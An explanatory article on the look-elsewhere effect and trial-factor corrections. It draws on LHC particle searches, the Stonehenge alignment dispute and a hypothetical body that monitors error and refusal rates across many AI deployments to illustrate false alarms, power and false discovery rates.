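# The look-elsewhere effect and false discovery control when scanning many outcomes for anomalies

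## Why large searches always turn up striking results

The look-elsewhere effect is a statistical problem that arises when someone searches many places for something unusual: a result that would be very surprising in a single test is likely to turn up somewhere if there are enough tests. The name comes from particle physics, where researchers scan wide ranges of possible masses for an excess of events that could mark a new particle. Statisticians call the same problem multiple comparisons, or more broadly selective inference, which covers any analysis that uses the same data both to choose what to test and to test it. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) give examples from clinical trials, where analysts look for the subgroup of patients that benefited, brain imaging, where researchers look for active regions, and genetics,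 where one study may test millions of variants for a link with a disease. The same problem affects anyone who monitors many AI systems for signs of change.

### One comparison

Suppose a company uses an AI model to answer customers' questions. A deployment is one such use of a model by one organisation. Over the past year, 2% of the answers contained an error, and that rate is the baseline. This month, reviewers grade 10,000 answers and find errors in 230, compared with the 200 expected at the baseline rate. Checking that count against the baseline is one comparison, meaning a single test of one outcome in one deployment.

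The count would rarely be exactly 200 even if the system had not changed, because chance partly determines which answers are wrong. The null hypothesis is that the count varies only by chance. If it holds, the monthly count has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so it falls between 186 and 214 in about two months out of three.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one seen. For 230 errors, the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.016. *Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023) gives the example of someone who bets on heads in ten tosses of a fair coin and loses eight times. The p-value is the chance of losing eight, nine or ten times, which is 5.5%.

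Physicists usually restate a p-value as a number of standard deviations, or sigma, from the average of a normal curve. This month's count is 30 errors above the average, or 2.1 sigma. A 3-sigma month would have 242 errors and a p-value of about 0.00135, or 1 in 740. A 5-sigma month would have 270 errors, and Grosso and colleagues give the p-value for 5 sigma as 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, about 1 in 3.5 million. Lyons compares that to guessing 22 coin tosses correctly in a row. These p-values are one-sided, meaning they count deviations in only one direction, here towards too many errors.

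An alarm is a comparison that the rule in use flags as anomalous. A 5% rule flags any p-value below 0.05, which here means about 223 errors or more. This month's 230 errors would raise an alarm under the 5% rule but not under a 3-sigma rule.

The p-value of 0.016 is calculated by assuming that nothing has changed, so it does not mean there is a 1.6% chance that nothing has changed. Estimating that chance also requires knowing how common real changes are among the things being tested, and the answer can differ enormously from the p-value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to physicians, statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found widespread misunderstandings in every group. Reading p-values as probabilities of hypotheses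 was among the common errors.

The remaining term is power, the probability that a real effect of a given size raises an alarm. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* defines it as one minus the long-run probability of missing a true effect, and notes that researchers can control it only if they know the effect size and can adjust the sample size. Suppose the company's true error rate has risen from 2% to 2.3%, so that monthly counts scatter around 230 instead of 200. A 5% rule will catch the rise in about 68% of months, a 3-sigma rule in about 21%, and a 5-sigma rule in about 0.4%. Grading four times as many answers would raise the 3-sigma figure to about 88%. Power therefore depends on the rule, the amount of data and the size of the change, and a claim that a monitoring system "would have noticed" means little without all three.

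### How chance accumulates

A 5% rule gives a single null comparison a 1-in-20 chance of a false alarm, which many people would accept. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, work out what happens when a biologist applies the same rule to twenty genes, none of which differs between patients and healthy people. Each test has a 0.95 chance of staying quiet. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 0.36. The chance of at least one false alarm is whatever remains, 0.64. In general, for m independent tests with a false-alarm probability of p each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

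1 − (1 − p)^m

At 100 tests the formula gives 0.994. Fourteen tests are already enough to make a false alarm more likely than not.

A stricter threshold only increases the number of tests needed to make a false positive likely. In Symmetry's *New discovery?*, an article for lay readers, the physicist Bob Cousins says that 800 broad searches for new particles would probably produce at least one impressive 3-sigma bump by chance. With p = 0.00135 and m = 800, the formula gives a 66% chance of this.

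For large searches, the average number of false alarms is more useful than the chance of at least one, which soon gets too close to certainty to be informative. The average is m × p. A geneticist who tested a million variants with a 5% rule, none of them linked to the disease, would get 50,000 false alarms on average. The formula for the chance of at least one false alarm requires independent tests, but the average is the same even if the tests are positively correlated. The correlation makes false alarms arrive in clumps, with quiet periods in between.

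### The alignments of Stonehenge

The formula is easy to apply when the number of tests is known. Often nobody has kept count, because the searcher reports one result and has forgotten, or never noticed, how many others they would have reported just as readily.

Lyons tells of an archaeologist who noticed that a line through two of the large stones at Stonehenge pointed at a particular ancient monument in France. He calculated that this alignment was very unlikely if the builders had placed the stones at random, and took it as evidence that they had aimed the line at the monument. But he would presumably have been just as impressed by a different pair of stones, or by a monument in another country. Lyons puts the chance that some pair of stones points at some ancient monument somewhere in the world above 50%. Physicists call the probability of the one specific alignment the local p-value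 and the probability of at least one such alignment the global p-value. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local p-value.

Lyons gives neither the archaeologist's name nor the calculation, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. A similar dispute over Stonehenge is well documented. In the 1960s the astronomer Gerald Hawkins claimed that lines between pairs of stones and other features of the site pointed to significant positions of the sun and moon far too often for coincidence. He counted 24 hits among 50 sight-lines, assuming that a random line had a 1-in-5 chance of a hit. In *Moonshine on Stonehenge* (1966), the archaeologist Richard Atkinson corrected Hawkins's figure for the probability of exactly 24 hits to 0.000006, and objected that Hawkins should have calculated the probability of at least 24.

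The figure of 50 was the bigger problem. The 14 points that Hawkins used allow 182 possible sight-lines, or 272 with three post-holes that he had left out. Atkinson removed the lines that were too short, or that the builders were unlikely to have used in a given direction, which left at least 111 and 159. With 111 lines and a 1-in-5 chance for each, about 22 hits would be expected without any design. Atkinson put the chance of at least 23 hits at 0.46 for the smaller total and 0.97 for the larger. Both men used practically the same alignments, but the probability rose from several in a million because Atkinson counted the lines that had missed.

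The builders may still have taken the sky into account. The main axis of Stonehenge does point roughly to the midsummer sunrise, as antiquaries had noticed by the eighteenth century. Atkinson showed only that chance would produce that many hits from such a large pool of lines, most of which nobody mentions.

### A hundred thousand comparisons a month

Suppose a body monitors 1,000 AI deployments and tracks 100 outcome measures for each, such as the error rate, the share of requests the system refuses and the number of user complaints. Every month it compares each measure with its baseline, making 100,000 comparisons. Suppose also that 100 of these comparisons involve a real shift and the other 99,900 involve only chance variation. A real monitoring body would not know these two numbers, but assuming them lets us count each rule's correct and incorrect results.

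The table shows the false alarms in a month when nothing has shifted anywhere, next to the power figures for the company's error rate.

| Rule | Errors in 10,000 answers needed for an alarm | Average false alarms a month, all 100,000 comparisons null | Power against a rise from 2% to 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 223 | about 5,000 | 68% |
| 3 sigma | 242 | about 135 | 21% |
| 5 sigma | 270 | about 0.03 | 0.4% |

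The 5-sigma rule would produce a false alarm about once every three years. The 3-sigma rule, which seems strict for a single deployment, would produce four or five a day.

People will talk most about the month's most extreme comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the largest deviation will exceed about 4.35 sigma in half of all months with nothing wrong. For a deployment like the customer-service one, that means 261 errors instead of 200, with a p-value of about 1 in 144,000. An analyst who brought only that deployment to a meeting could calculate the p-value correctly and still make a persuasive case for a problem that does not exist. The p-value is misleading because the analyst picked the deployment for its p-value, but it would be a fair guide if the analyst had picked the deployment before seeing the data.

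A p-value can be far from the probability that an alarm is false, as the example shows once the 100 real shifts are put back in. Under the 3-sigma rule, the 99,900 null comparisons still yield about 135 false alarms. Even if all 100 real shifts raised an alarm, 57% of the month's 235 alarms would be false, although each has a p-value of 0.00135 or less. Under the 5% rule, the share would be 98%. The average of this share over many months is roughly the false discovery rate. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* also stresses that the percentage in a 5% rule applies only to null comparisons. Because real data contain an unknown mixture of true and false null hypotheses, it explains, the proportion of results that are false positives cannot be worked out from the 5%.

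### Two ways to fail

The first way the monitoring body can fail is by getting more false alarms than it can investigate. Suppose an investigator needs half a day to rule out a false alarm. Five thousand false alarms a month would then take 2,500 working days, the full time of roughly 120 people, and the few alarms that mattered would be somewhere in the same queue. With 135 false alarms a month, the work would take about three people, which a serious organisation could manage.

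The second way to fail is to miss real shifts. If all 100 real shifts were as large as the rise from 2% to 2.3%, the 3-sigma rule would catch about 21 of them in a month, and the 5-sigma rule would usually catch none. A shift that is small compared with the monthly noise can still have large effects. With that rise, a deployment that answers a million questions a month would give 3,000 more wrong answers each month. Missed shifts are also harder to notice than false alarms, because false alarms add to the workload, while a missed shift leaves the dashboard looking just as it would in a month with no problems.

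For a given amount of data, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real anomalies. Grosso and colleagues note that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's framework for hypothesis testing explicitly treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between these two errors, with weights that depend on the problem. The same threshold is therefore unlikely to suit both a physics collaboration and a monitoring body. A collaboration that announces a particle that does not exist may send its whole field in the wrong direction, while a monitoring body that opens an unnecessary inquiry loses half a day.

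## Local and global significance: how the trial factor is calculated

Unlike the monitoring body, which knows how many comparisons it makes, a physicist looking for a new particle usually has no definite number to use, because the particle's mass could lie anywhere in a continuous range and tests at neighbouring masses use much the same data. Testing 1,000 masses instead of 500 may add hardly any new chances of a fluke. Physicists therefore calculate the trial factor another way, and their standard method needs only about a hundred simulations.

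### A bump of unknown position

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons, and its detectors record the particles that come out. Physicists use the energies and momenta of those particles to calculate a mass for each collision, then plot the number of collisions at each mass. Known processes produce a smooth curve, called the background. A new particle would add collisions around its mass, making a bump in the curve.

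If a theory predicted the mass exactly, one test at that mass would be enough, and its local p-value would fairly measure the evidence. When the mass is unknown, the physicist scans the range and reports the largest excess. The global p-value is the probability that the background alone produces an excess at least that significant somewhere in the range.

At each mass m, the physicist fits the data once with background only and once with a bump at m whose size can vary. The quantity q(m) is twice the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second fit's likelihood to the first's, so it measures how much the bump improves the fit. Wilks' theorem implies that, when there is no particle and plenty of data, q at a fixed mass is distributed like the square of a standard normal variable. The local significance is therefore the square root of q, so an excess with q = 9 has a local significance of 3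 sigma.

The theorem fails for the largest q in the range because it assumes that every fitted parameter has a true value even under the null hypothesis. If there is no particle, its mass has no true value, and the best-fit mass is the location of the largest fluctuation. Grosso and colleagues show this with a simulated dataset of 100,000 events and no signal. Its largest excess reached 2.1 sigma, a local p-value of about 0.02, but in that search, chance alone produces an excess at least that large somewhere in the range about 65% of the time.

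The statistician R. B. Davies worked out the theory in papers published in 1977 and 1987. One of his examples was a trend line whose slope may change at an unknown point. A nominal 5% test that ignored the search for the change point gave false alarms 20.8% of the time. The monitoring body would face the same problem if it looked for the month in which a deployment's error rate began to climb, because there is no such month if the rate never climbed.

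A physicist can always estimate global significance by simulating the experiment many times without a particle, running the full search on each simulated dataset, and counting how often the largest excess is at least as significant as the real one. But Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, point out that a 5-sigma result would take about ten million simulations.

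### Counting upcrossings

Plotted against mass, q makes a wavy line. An upcrossing of a level c is a point where the line rises from below c to above it as the mass increases. The line can only exceed c somewhere in the range if it starts above c at the lower end or has at least one upcrossing. The chance that it starts above c is the local p-value, and the chance of at least one upcrossing cannot exceed the average number of upcrossings. Hence the Davies bound:

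global p ≤ local p + average number of upcrossings of c

The bound is loose at low levels because one dataset often has several upcrossings. At the high levels that matter for a discovery, upcrossings are rare and a dataset almost never has more than one, so the two sides of the bound are nearly equal.

Counting upcrossings of a high level directly would save no work, since they are about as rare as the flukes themselves. Gross and Vitells instead count them at a low level c₀, where almost every simulation has several, and extrapolate. Davies had derived how the average falls as the level rises. When the size of the bump is the only signal parameter fitted at each mass, the rule is

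average at c = average at c₀ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

The range, the background and the detector's resolution affect only the average at c₀, which is why a small set of simulations is enough.

Gross and Vitells tested the method on an artificial search over masses from 0 to 120, with bumps that widen as the mass increases. They simulated 100 datasets without a signal, which averaged 4.34 ± 0.11 upcrossings of c₀ = 0.5 (about 0.7 sigma). Raising the level to c = 25 (5 sigma) reduces the expected average by a factor of about 209,000, to one upcrossing in roughly 48,000 datasets. As a check, they simulated about a million more datasets without a signal, and at high levels the predicted p-values agreed very well with the observed ones. Only about 20 of these datasets would be expected to reach 5 sigma, so the check is less precise there than at lower levels.

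For large excesses, the trial factor is approximately

trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × N × Z ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × Z

Here Z is the local significance in sigma, and N is the effective number of independent regions in the range. N, which equals 4.34 × e^0.25, comes from the same count of upcrossings. Gross and Vitells give its value as 5.58.

For a local excess of 5 sigma, the trial factor is about 36. The local p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ becomes a global p-value of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is 4.3 sigma. For a local excess of 3 sigma, the factor is about 22, the p-value rises from 0.00135 to 0.030, and 1.9 sigma remain. (Gross and Vitells count deficits as well as excesses. That doubles both p-values and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the factor also holds for one-sided p-values.)

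With N separate tests at fixed masses, the factor would be about N. It is larger here because the search also adjusts the bump's position within each region to find the best fit, which acts like one more free parameter. This freedom matters more for larger excesses, so the factor grows with Z.

### The correction in real searches

The best-known application is the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, when the ATLAS and CMS detectors at the LHC found an excess near 125 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the unit particle physicists use for mass). In *Observation of a new particle* (2012), the ATLAS collaboration reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global significance of 5.1 sigma over the range from 110 to 600 GeV. Grosso and colleagues put the trial factor at roughly 100, but because the global figure is rounded, the factor could be anywhere from about 75 to 130. CMS had 5.0 sigma locally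 and, according to *The Higgs Boson in the Standard Model* (2012), 4.5 or 4.6 globally, depending on the range.

ATLAS had a much weaker result when it had only the 2011 data. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) reported a local excess of 2.9 sigma near 126 GeV. The collaboration estimated a 15% chance that the background would produce an excess at least as significant somewhere between 110 and 600 GeV.

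*Search for dijet resonances in events with an isolated charged lepton* (2020) reports an ordinary search with no discovery. The ATLAS collaboration looked for particles that decay into two jets, which are sprays of particles, in collisions that also produced an electron or a muon. The search covered masses from 220 to 6,300 GeV and did not fix the width of the bump. An algorithm called BumpHunter tried windows at every possible position, with widths from two bins of the plot to half the range. The largest excess, near 1,300 GeV, had a local significance of 2.8 sigma. Comparison with simulated datasets gave a global p-value of 0.31, or 0.5 sigma. Estimating a p-value that large by simulation takes little computing, because a few hundred simulated datasets already give a decent estimate.

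Another ATLAS search looked for particles that decay into two photons. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) describes an excess at 750 GeV in the 2015 data. Its local significance was 3.9 sigma, and its global significance, which accounts for the scan over both mass and width, was 2.1 sigma.

The trial factors in the table come from converting the published figures to p-values and dividing, so they are approximate.

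| Search | Range | Local significance | Global significance | Trial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS Higgs, 2011 data | 110–600 GeV | 2.9 | about 1 | 80 |
| ATLAS Higgs, 2011 and 2012 data | 110–600 GeV | 5.9 | 5.1 | 100 |
| The same | 110–150 GeV | 5.9 | 5.3 | 35 |
| CMS Higgs, 2011 and 2012 data | 110–145 GeV | 5.0 | 4.5 | 12 |
| ATLAS two jets and a lepton | 220–6,300 GeV | 2.8 | 0.5 | 120 |
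| ATLAS two photons, 2015 data | mass and width | 3.9 | 2.1 | 370 |

The Higgs excess and the two-jet excess had similar trial factors, but the correction lowered the significance of the Higgs excess by 0.8 sigma and that of the two-jet excess by 2.3 sigma. In the tail of a normal curve, each additional sigma shrinks the p-value by a larger factor than the last. A hundredfold increase in the p-value therefore lowers the significance only slightly near 6 sigma but removes most of it near 3 sigma. This means a searcher who expects large effects can search much more widely than one who expects small effects.

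A global significance does not establish whether an effect is real. The 2011 ATLAS Higgs excess had a global significance of only about 1 sigma, yet the particle exists. The two-photon excess at 750 GeV had a global significance of 2.1 sigma, and *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* concludes that it was a fluctuation, since later data showed no noticeable excess at that mass. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect a Higgs boson and none as strong to expect a particle at 750 GeV, but a global p-value does not reflect such reasons. The 2011 ATLAS figure also does not include the separate CMS excess of 3.1 sigma at 124 GeV.

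### What sets the size of the factor

As a rule of thumb, the trial factor is the range searched divided by the width of the signal as it would appear in the data, including blurring by the detector. A narrower signal has more non-overlapping positions within that range, and a random fluctuation could look like a signal at any of them.

Grosso and colleagues make the rule more exact for bumps that are much narrower than the range:

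trial factor ≈ 1 + κ × range / width

The coefficient κ is about 0.93 for a local significance of 3 sigma, 1.2 for 4 sigma and 1.5 for 5 sigma. The simulated search covered a range of 10 with a bump width of 0.2, so the simple rule gives a trial factor of 50. The formula gives about 48 at 3 sigma and about 75 at 5 sigma. The simple rule is therefore accurate around 3 sigma but too lenient at 5 sigma, the level at which physicists claim discoveries.

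The number of masses tested matters much less, provided they are close together. The same search tested 350 masses. At q = 10, or 3.2 sigma, brute force gave a trial factor of 50.2 and the Gross-Vitells method gave 52.1. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the local p-value by the number of tests, would have used a factor of 350, which is safe but about seven times too strict.

Two teams searching the same range of the same data can also get different trial factors if one looks for narrow bumps and the other for wide ones. A test for wide bumps averages over many small fluctuations, so the background has fewer chances to produce a false signal.

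The width of the search range alone is a poor guide to the trial factor. In the ATLAS figures, going from 110–150 GeV to 110–600 GeV makes the range about twelve times as wide but the trial factor only about three times as large. According to *Observation of a new particle*, the factor also depends on the mass resolution of the channels. The two-photon channel, one of the two with the sharpest resolution, covered only 110 to 150 GeV, and Grosso and colleagues note that resolution usually gets worse at higher masses. The extra 450 GeV therefore held relatively few distinct positions.

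The monitoring body's comparisons are more like widely spaced masses, because no smooth curve connects the error rate of one deployment with the complaint count of another. Grosso and colleagues find that when test points are further apart than the width of a bump, the trial factor is close to the number of points, and the Gross-Vitells method overestimates it, by about a factor of two in their example. For 100,000 independent comparisons, the factor is therefore close to 100,000 when the p-value is very small. A single 5-sigma alarm would have a global p-value of about 0.028, or 1.9 sigma. Overlap between comparisons, such as two measures graded on the same answers, would lower the factor, but the body can't calculate by how much because it has no known signal width.

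### Several unknowns at once

Many searches scan more than one unknown. The two-photon search scanned mass and width, and a search for sources of neutrinos scans two coordinates on the sky. With two unknowns, q is a landscape instead of a line, and the places where it exceeds c are islands. Grosso and colleagues describe how Vitells and Gross extended their method to this case. They replace the number of upcrossings with the Euler characteristic, which in two dimensions is the number of islands minus the number of holes in them. At high levels the holes disappear and there is rarely more than one island, so the average Euler characteristic is close to the probability that there is any island at all. For one fitted signal strength,

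global p ≈ local p + e^(−c/2) × (N₁ + N₂ × √c)

N₁ and N₂ depend on the shape of the search region and on how quickly q varies across it. Both coefficients are unknown, so the physicist measures the Euler characteristic at two low levels and solves for them. Vitells and Gross needed as few as 20 simulations for this. They checked the formula against 200,000 full simulations of a search for point sources by IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole.

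Because of the extra √c, which is the local significance Z, the trial factor now grows roughly with the square of Z. When the width is scanned, the narrowest widths contribute most of the factor because narrow bumps can occupy the most distinguishable positions. Grosso and colleagues advise that the lower limit on the width should have a physical justification, such as the detector's resolution. They also describe an open problem in searches that scan one unknown continuously but test only a handful of values of another, such as the lifetime of a particle that travels some distance before it decays. Neither the formulas for continuous scans nor the corrections for separate tests fully cover that mixture, although brute-force calculation still works.

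### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis compares the hypothesis that there is a particle somewhere in the mass range with the hypothesis that there is only background. It does this with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed data under the particle hypothesis divided by their probability under the background hypothesis. The particle hypothesis does not specify a mass, so the probability of the data under it is an average over every mass in the range, weighted by the prior probability of each mass. If the prior is spread evenly, the average comes mostly from a narrow strip of masses around the excess, because a bump elsewhere would fit the data badly.

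Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, connect the resulting penalty to the trial factor. If the size of the bump is treated as known, then

Bayes factor ≈ e^(Z²/2) / N_B, where N_B = range / (√(2π) × σ)

and σ is the precision with which the data locate the excess. In the simulated search by Grosso and colleagues, an excess of 3.2 sigma makes the data e^5, or 148, times as likely with a bump at the best position as without one. N_B averages about 52, so the Bayes factor is less than 3. What looked like strong evidence for a particle at one mass is weak evidence for a particle somewhere in the range.

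The formula gives another explanation of why the trial factor grows with Z. A larger excess has a sharper peak, so σ shrinks in proportion to 1/Z and more distinguishable positions fit into the range.

Bayer and Seljak then use N_B to get an ordinary p-value without any simulations:

global p ≈ 1 − e^(−N_B × local p)

Grosso and colleagues' trial factor averaged 52.2 in their comparison, close to the 50.2 from brute force. It varied by about 10 between datasets because it depends on the width of the observed peak, but this changes the global significance by less than 0.1 sigma at the discovery level. The method requires a smooth, roughly bell-shaped peak and a resolution that does not vary much across the range. A later variant estimates the factor by counting the smaller peaks in the observed data, with a statistical uncertainty of 10–20% in the global p-value. It assumes those peaks are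 noise, so it could be useful when there is no reliable simulation of the background, as long as real effects are rare.

The Bayesian and frequentist penalties agree only for the position of the bump. A full Bayesian analysis must also spread prior probability over the bump's possible sizes, which adds a second penalty that the trial factor doesn't include. If the prior on size is broad enough, the analysis favours "no particle" whatever the data. Bayer and Seljak avoid this by setting the prior's width from the bump's fitted size. They defend this choice as the narrowest prior consistent with the measured size, but a strict Bayesian could object that a prior should not depend on the data.

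### Why exclusions need no correction

Most searches find nothing and report which masses they can rule out. The ATLAS paper that announced the new particle also excluded, at 95% confidence, a Higgs boson with the predicted properties at masses of 111 to 122 GeV and 131 to 559 GeV. Physicists apply no trial factor to such exclusions, even though they test many masses.

Exclusions need no trial factor because they reverse the hypotheses. At each mass, the physicist assumes that the particle exists with its predicted strength and tests whether the data are too low to fit. If the particle does exist at that mass, a 95% rule wrongly excludes it at most 5% of the time. The particle has only one mass, so even if the physicist tests 1,000 masses, at most one exclusion can be false, and the chance of any false exclusion is still at most 5%. In a search for a discovery, the hypothesis being tested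 is that there is nothing at a given mass. That can be true at all 1,000 masses at once, and each adds another chance of a false alarm. Grosso and colleagues cite a proof by Richard Lockhart that the trial factor cannot exceed the number of tested hypotheses that can be true at once, which is one for the mass of a single particle.

An exclusion can also go wrong if the background fluctuates downwards, because the data may then seem to rule out a signal too weak for the experiment to detect. *The Role of Statistics in the Discovery of a Higgs Boson* (van Dyk, 2014) explains the usual safeguard, called CLs. Physicists divide the probability of a result this low if the particle exists by the probability if it doesn't, and exclude the particle only if the ratio is below 5%. When the experiment cannot tell the two cases apart, the ratio is close to one, so the particle is not excluded.

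The exemption from the trial factor would not extend to the monitoring body, because many deployments can get worse at the same time. The body might want to certify that a deployment's error rate has not risen from 2% to 2.3%. A 95% rule would allow it to do so whenever reviewers found about 205 errors or fewer in 10,000 answers. If all 100 real shifts in a month were rises from 2% to 2.3%, the body would wrongly clear about five of them on average, and it would almost certainly clear at least one.

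## Which comparisons count as part of the search

A trial factor depends on which comparisons count as places the anomaly could have turned up. Statisticians call this set of comparisons the family, and people disagree about what belongs in it. The obvious family for the monitoring body is the month's 100,000 comparisons. But the operator of one deployment could argue for the 100 measures on that deployment, and a sceptic could argue for every comparison the body has ever made. All three could calculate correctly and still get very different global p-values.

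### From one plot to a whole laboratory

Grosso and colleagues describe search spaces that nest inside one another. The smallest is a single plot, such as the mass range in a Higgs search. A larger one covers many analyses, for example all of an experiment's searches for one class of theories, and the largest covers everything a laboratory does.

Even for a single plot, people can disagree about where the range should begin and end. Before the LHC started, experiments at LEP, an earlier collider at CERN, had excluded a Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. Leaving those masses out of the LHC search would have reduced the trial factor. Grosso and colleagues think it is better to keep them in, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong excess had appeared there. This suggests that, in general, a comparison belongs to the family if an alarm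 there would have led to the same kind of claim. Atkinson used much the same test at Stonehenge when he dropped the sight-lines that the builders were unlikely to have used.

Some physicists correct across many plots. The CDF experiment at the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, sorted its collisions into 399 groups by the particles they produced and scanned 5,036 mass distributions. A similar CMS search, MUSiC, corrects in two steps. For each distribution, about 100,000 simulated datasets give a p-value that accounts for the scan within that distribution. Further simulations then show how often the smallest of these p-values would be as small as the smallest one in the real data.

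Nobody formally corrects for all the analyses a laboratory runs. Physicists assume that each analysis has its own scientific motivation, and they rely on the strict 5-sigma threshold to limit false discoveries across them.

The same excess can therefore matter to a graduate student, who considers how often chance would produce one that large in a single analysis, but not to the laboratory's director, who considers all the laboratory's analyses and may expect several such excesses a year. The monitoring body can also take a narrow or broad view. Suppose one deployment has 260 errors in 10,000 answers when 200 were expected, an excess of 4.3 sigma. The table shows how likely chance is to produce a deviation at least that large somewhere, if the comparisons are independent.

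| Who is looking | Comparisons in a month | Chance of at least one such deviation |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who checks one measure | 1 | 1 in 110,000 |
| The operator of one deployment | 100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| A regulator of 50 deployments | 5,000 | 4.5% |
| The director of the monitoring body | 100,000 | 60% |

The operator can use the second row only if they would have checked the deployment anyway. If the monitoring body calls because this deployment topped its monthly list, the search covered 100,000 comparisons and the last row applies.

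Conventions don't always follow this logic. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, point out that geneticists use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ to allow for roughly a million variants, but don't adjust it for the number of traits they study.

### Twenty-eight histograms

Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, estimated how much the number of plots matters. They counted seven kinds of object that an LHC detector can identify: jets, jets from bottom quarks, photons, and electrons and muons of each charge. These form 28 pairs, each with its own mass histogram.

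They used the smooth curve that fits the two-jet masses in the ATLAS search with a 2.8-sigma excess to generate random histograms containing no new particle. Each histogram had between a thousand and 100 million events. For each set of 28 histograms, they ran BumpHunter and recorded whether any histogram had a local excess above a given level. They generated 100 million simulated experiments in total.

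A local excess of 5 sigma in any of the 28 histograms had a global significance of only 2.5 to 2.8 sigma. The probability of chance alone producing such an excess somewhere in the search was between 1 in 390 and 1 in 160. With 280 histograms, the global significance fell to about 1.5 sigma, a probability of about 1 in 15.

Most of the correction still comes from the scan within each histogram. The figures for 28 histograms imply a total trial factor of about 9,000 to 22,000, or roughly 300 to 800 per histogram. The factor per histogram is this large because BumpHunter tries every position and many widths. Published searches usually correct for this scan but not for the number of histograms. The ATLAS search examined three mass distributions, but its global p-value of 0.31 corrects for the scan of only one. If the three were independent, the chance of an equally significant excess in at least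 one would be about 67%.

Chekanov and Weik extrapolate that a search of more than 28 histograms would need a local significance above 7 sigma to reach 5 sigma globally. This figure is less certain than the others because it comes from a curve fitted to simulations that stop at 6 sigma.

The simulations also treat the histograms as independent and give them the same shape. Real histograms often rise and fall together, for example because collisions that produce more particles add entries to many of them at once. The effective number of histograms is then smaller, and the true global significance is higher. Chekanov and Weik therefore describe their results as a conservative first approximation and warn against using them as a universal conversion rule.

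The LHC's record gives some reason to doubt the independence assumption. Chekanov and Weik estimate that a 4.5-sigma local excess in 28 histograms amounts to about 1 sigma globally, and the experiments have examined far more than 28. Yet Chekanov and Weik know of no excess that large in the ATLAS or CMS searches for new physics. They suggest that correlations between histograms may be one reason, along with instrumental uncertainties and the way physicists blind their analyses.

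### Choices made after seeing the data

Chekanov and Weik could count their histograms, but an analyst who runs only one test may still have searched widely if the data influenced the choice of test. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. It requires no dishonesty, and the analyst may not be aware of it.

Suppose the monitoring body's analyst notices that a deployment made more errors than usual in questions about refunds. The analyst tests refund questions against last year's rate and gets a p-value of 0.01. If the errors had been about deliveries, the analyst would have tested deliveries. If last year had been unusual, the analyst would have used the last three months as the baseline. Only one test appears in the record, but the 1% false-alarm rate would hold only if the analyst would have run that same test whatever the data looked like.

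Grosso and colleagues cite a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who thought such choices could turn a fluctuation of 2 or 3 sigma into an apparent 4 or 5. "All it takes is a little enthusiasm," he wrote. They also cite the statistician David Freedman's work on a more formal version of the problem. If an analyst tries to predict a quantity from many variables unrelated to it, keeps the ones that look promising, and refits the model using only those, the remaining variables reliably appear significant.

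Correcting for the tests that the analyst ran does not solve this. A Bonferroni correction for the five tests in a paper gives false reassurance if the data could have led the analyst to run fifty others. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, notes that if nobody planned specific tests, the number of potential tests may be indeterminate, which makes a meaningful correction impossible.

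Researchers can sometimes calibrate the whole search process, including the judgment of the person looking at the data. In the 1960s, the physicist Gerald Lynch wrote a program called GAME that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones, all generated from a smooth curve without a bump. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own. Any simulated histogram he picked was a false positive, so the test worked without a count of the features that might have caught his eye.

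### Machine-learning detectors

Some machine-learning methods also make comparisons that can't be counted. A traditional search for a bump uses a template with a fixed shape, so a random fluctuation can pass for a signal only if it has that shape. An anomaly detector may instead train a flexible model to distinguish the observed data from a reference sample, such as simulated background. The model can adapt to a fluctuation of any shape, anywhere in the data and across many variables at once. Training therefore searches through an enormous number of possible anomalies, even though the model produces a single score and appears to be one test.

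A model that trains on the data it then tests performs a hidden search, whose size depends on how fine a pattern the model can pick out. In a neural network, the architecture, the training procedure and any constraints on the model together determine how fine that pattern can be. A classifier trained to recognise one specified signal and then left unchanged needs no correction for its training.

Grosso and colleagues recommend calibrating the entire procedure where possible. The analyst simulates datasets without a signal, as for any global p-value, but also trains the detector from scratch on each one. Every simulated dataset then goes through the same hidden search, so the analyst doesn't have to measure its size. But calibrating to 5 sigma would take about ten million training runs, one per simulation, and the Gross-Vitells shortcut does not work because the scores generally don't follow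 the distribution it assumes.

The monitoring body could sometimes do this without a simulator. To compare this month's answers with last month's, it could pool them, then repeatedly shuffle the month labels, retrain the detector and record the score. If nothing had changed, the real labels would tend to score no higher than the shuffled ones. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The method would give wrong p-values if the two months differed for an innocent reason, such as a holiday that changed what customers asked about.

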